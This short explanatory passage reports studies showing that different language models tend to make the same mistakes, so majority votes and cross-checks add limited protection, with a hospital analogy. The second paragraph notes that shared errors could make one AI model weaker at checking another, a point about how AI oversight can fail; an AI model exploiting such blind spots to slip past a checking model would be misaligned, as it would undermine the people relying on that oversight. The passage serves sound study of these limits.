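Using several different models gives limited protection against errors, because the models can make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on the same legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often chose a different answer.

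The problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend and warned that it could make one AI model less effective at checking another. If a hospital bought a second diagnostic program to check its first, both might miss illness in the same patients.
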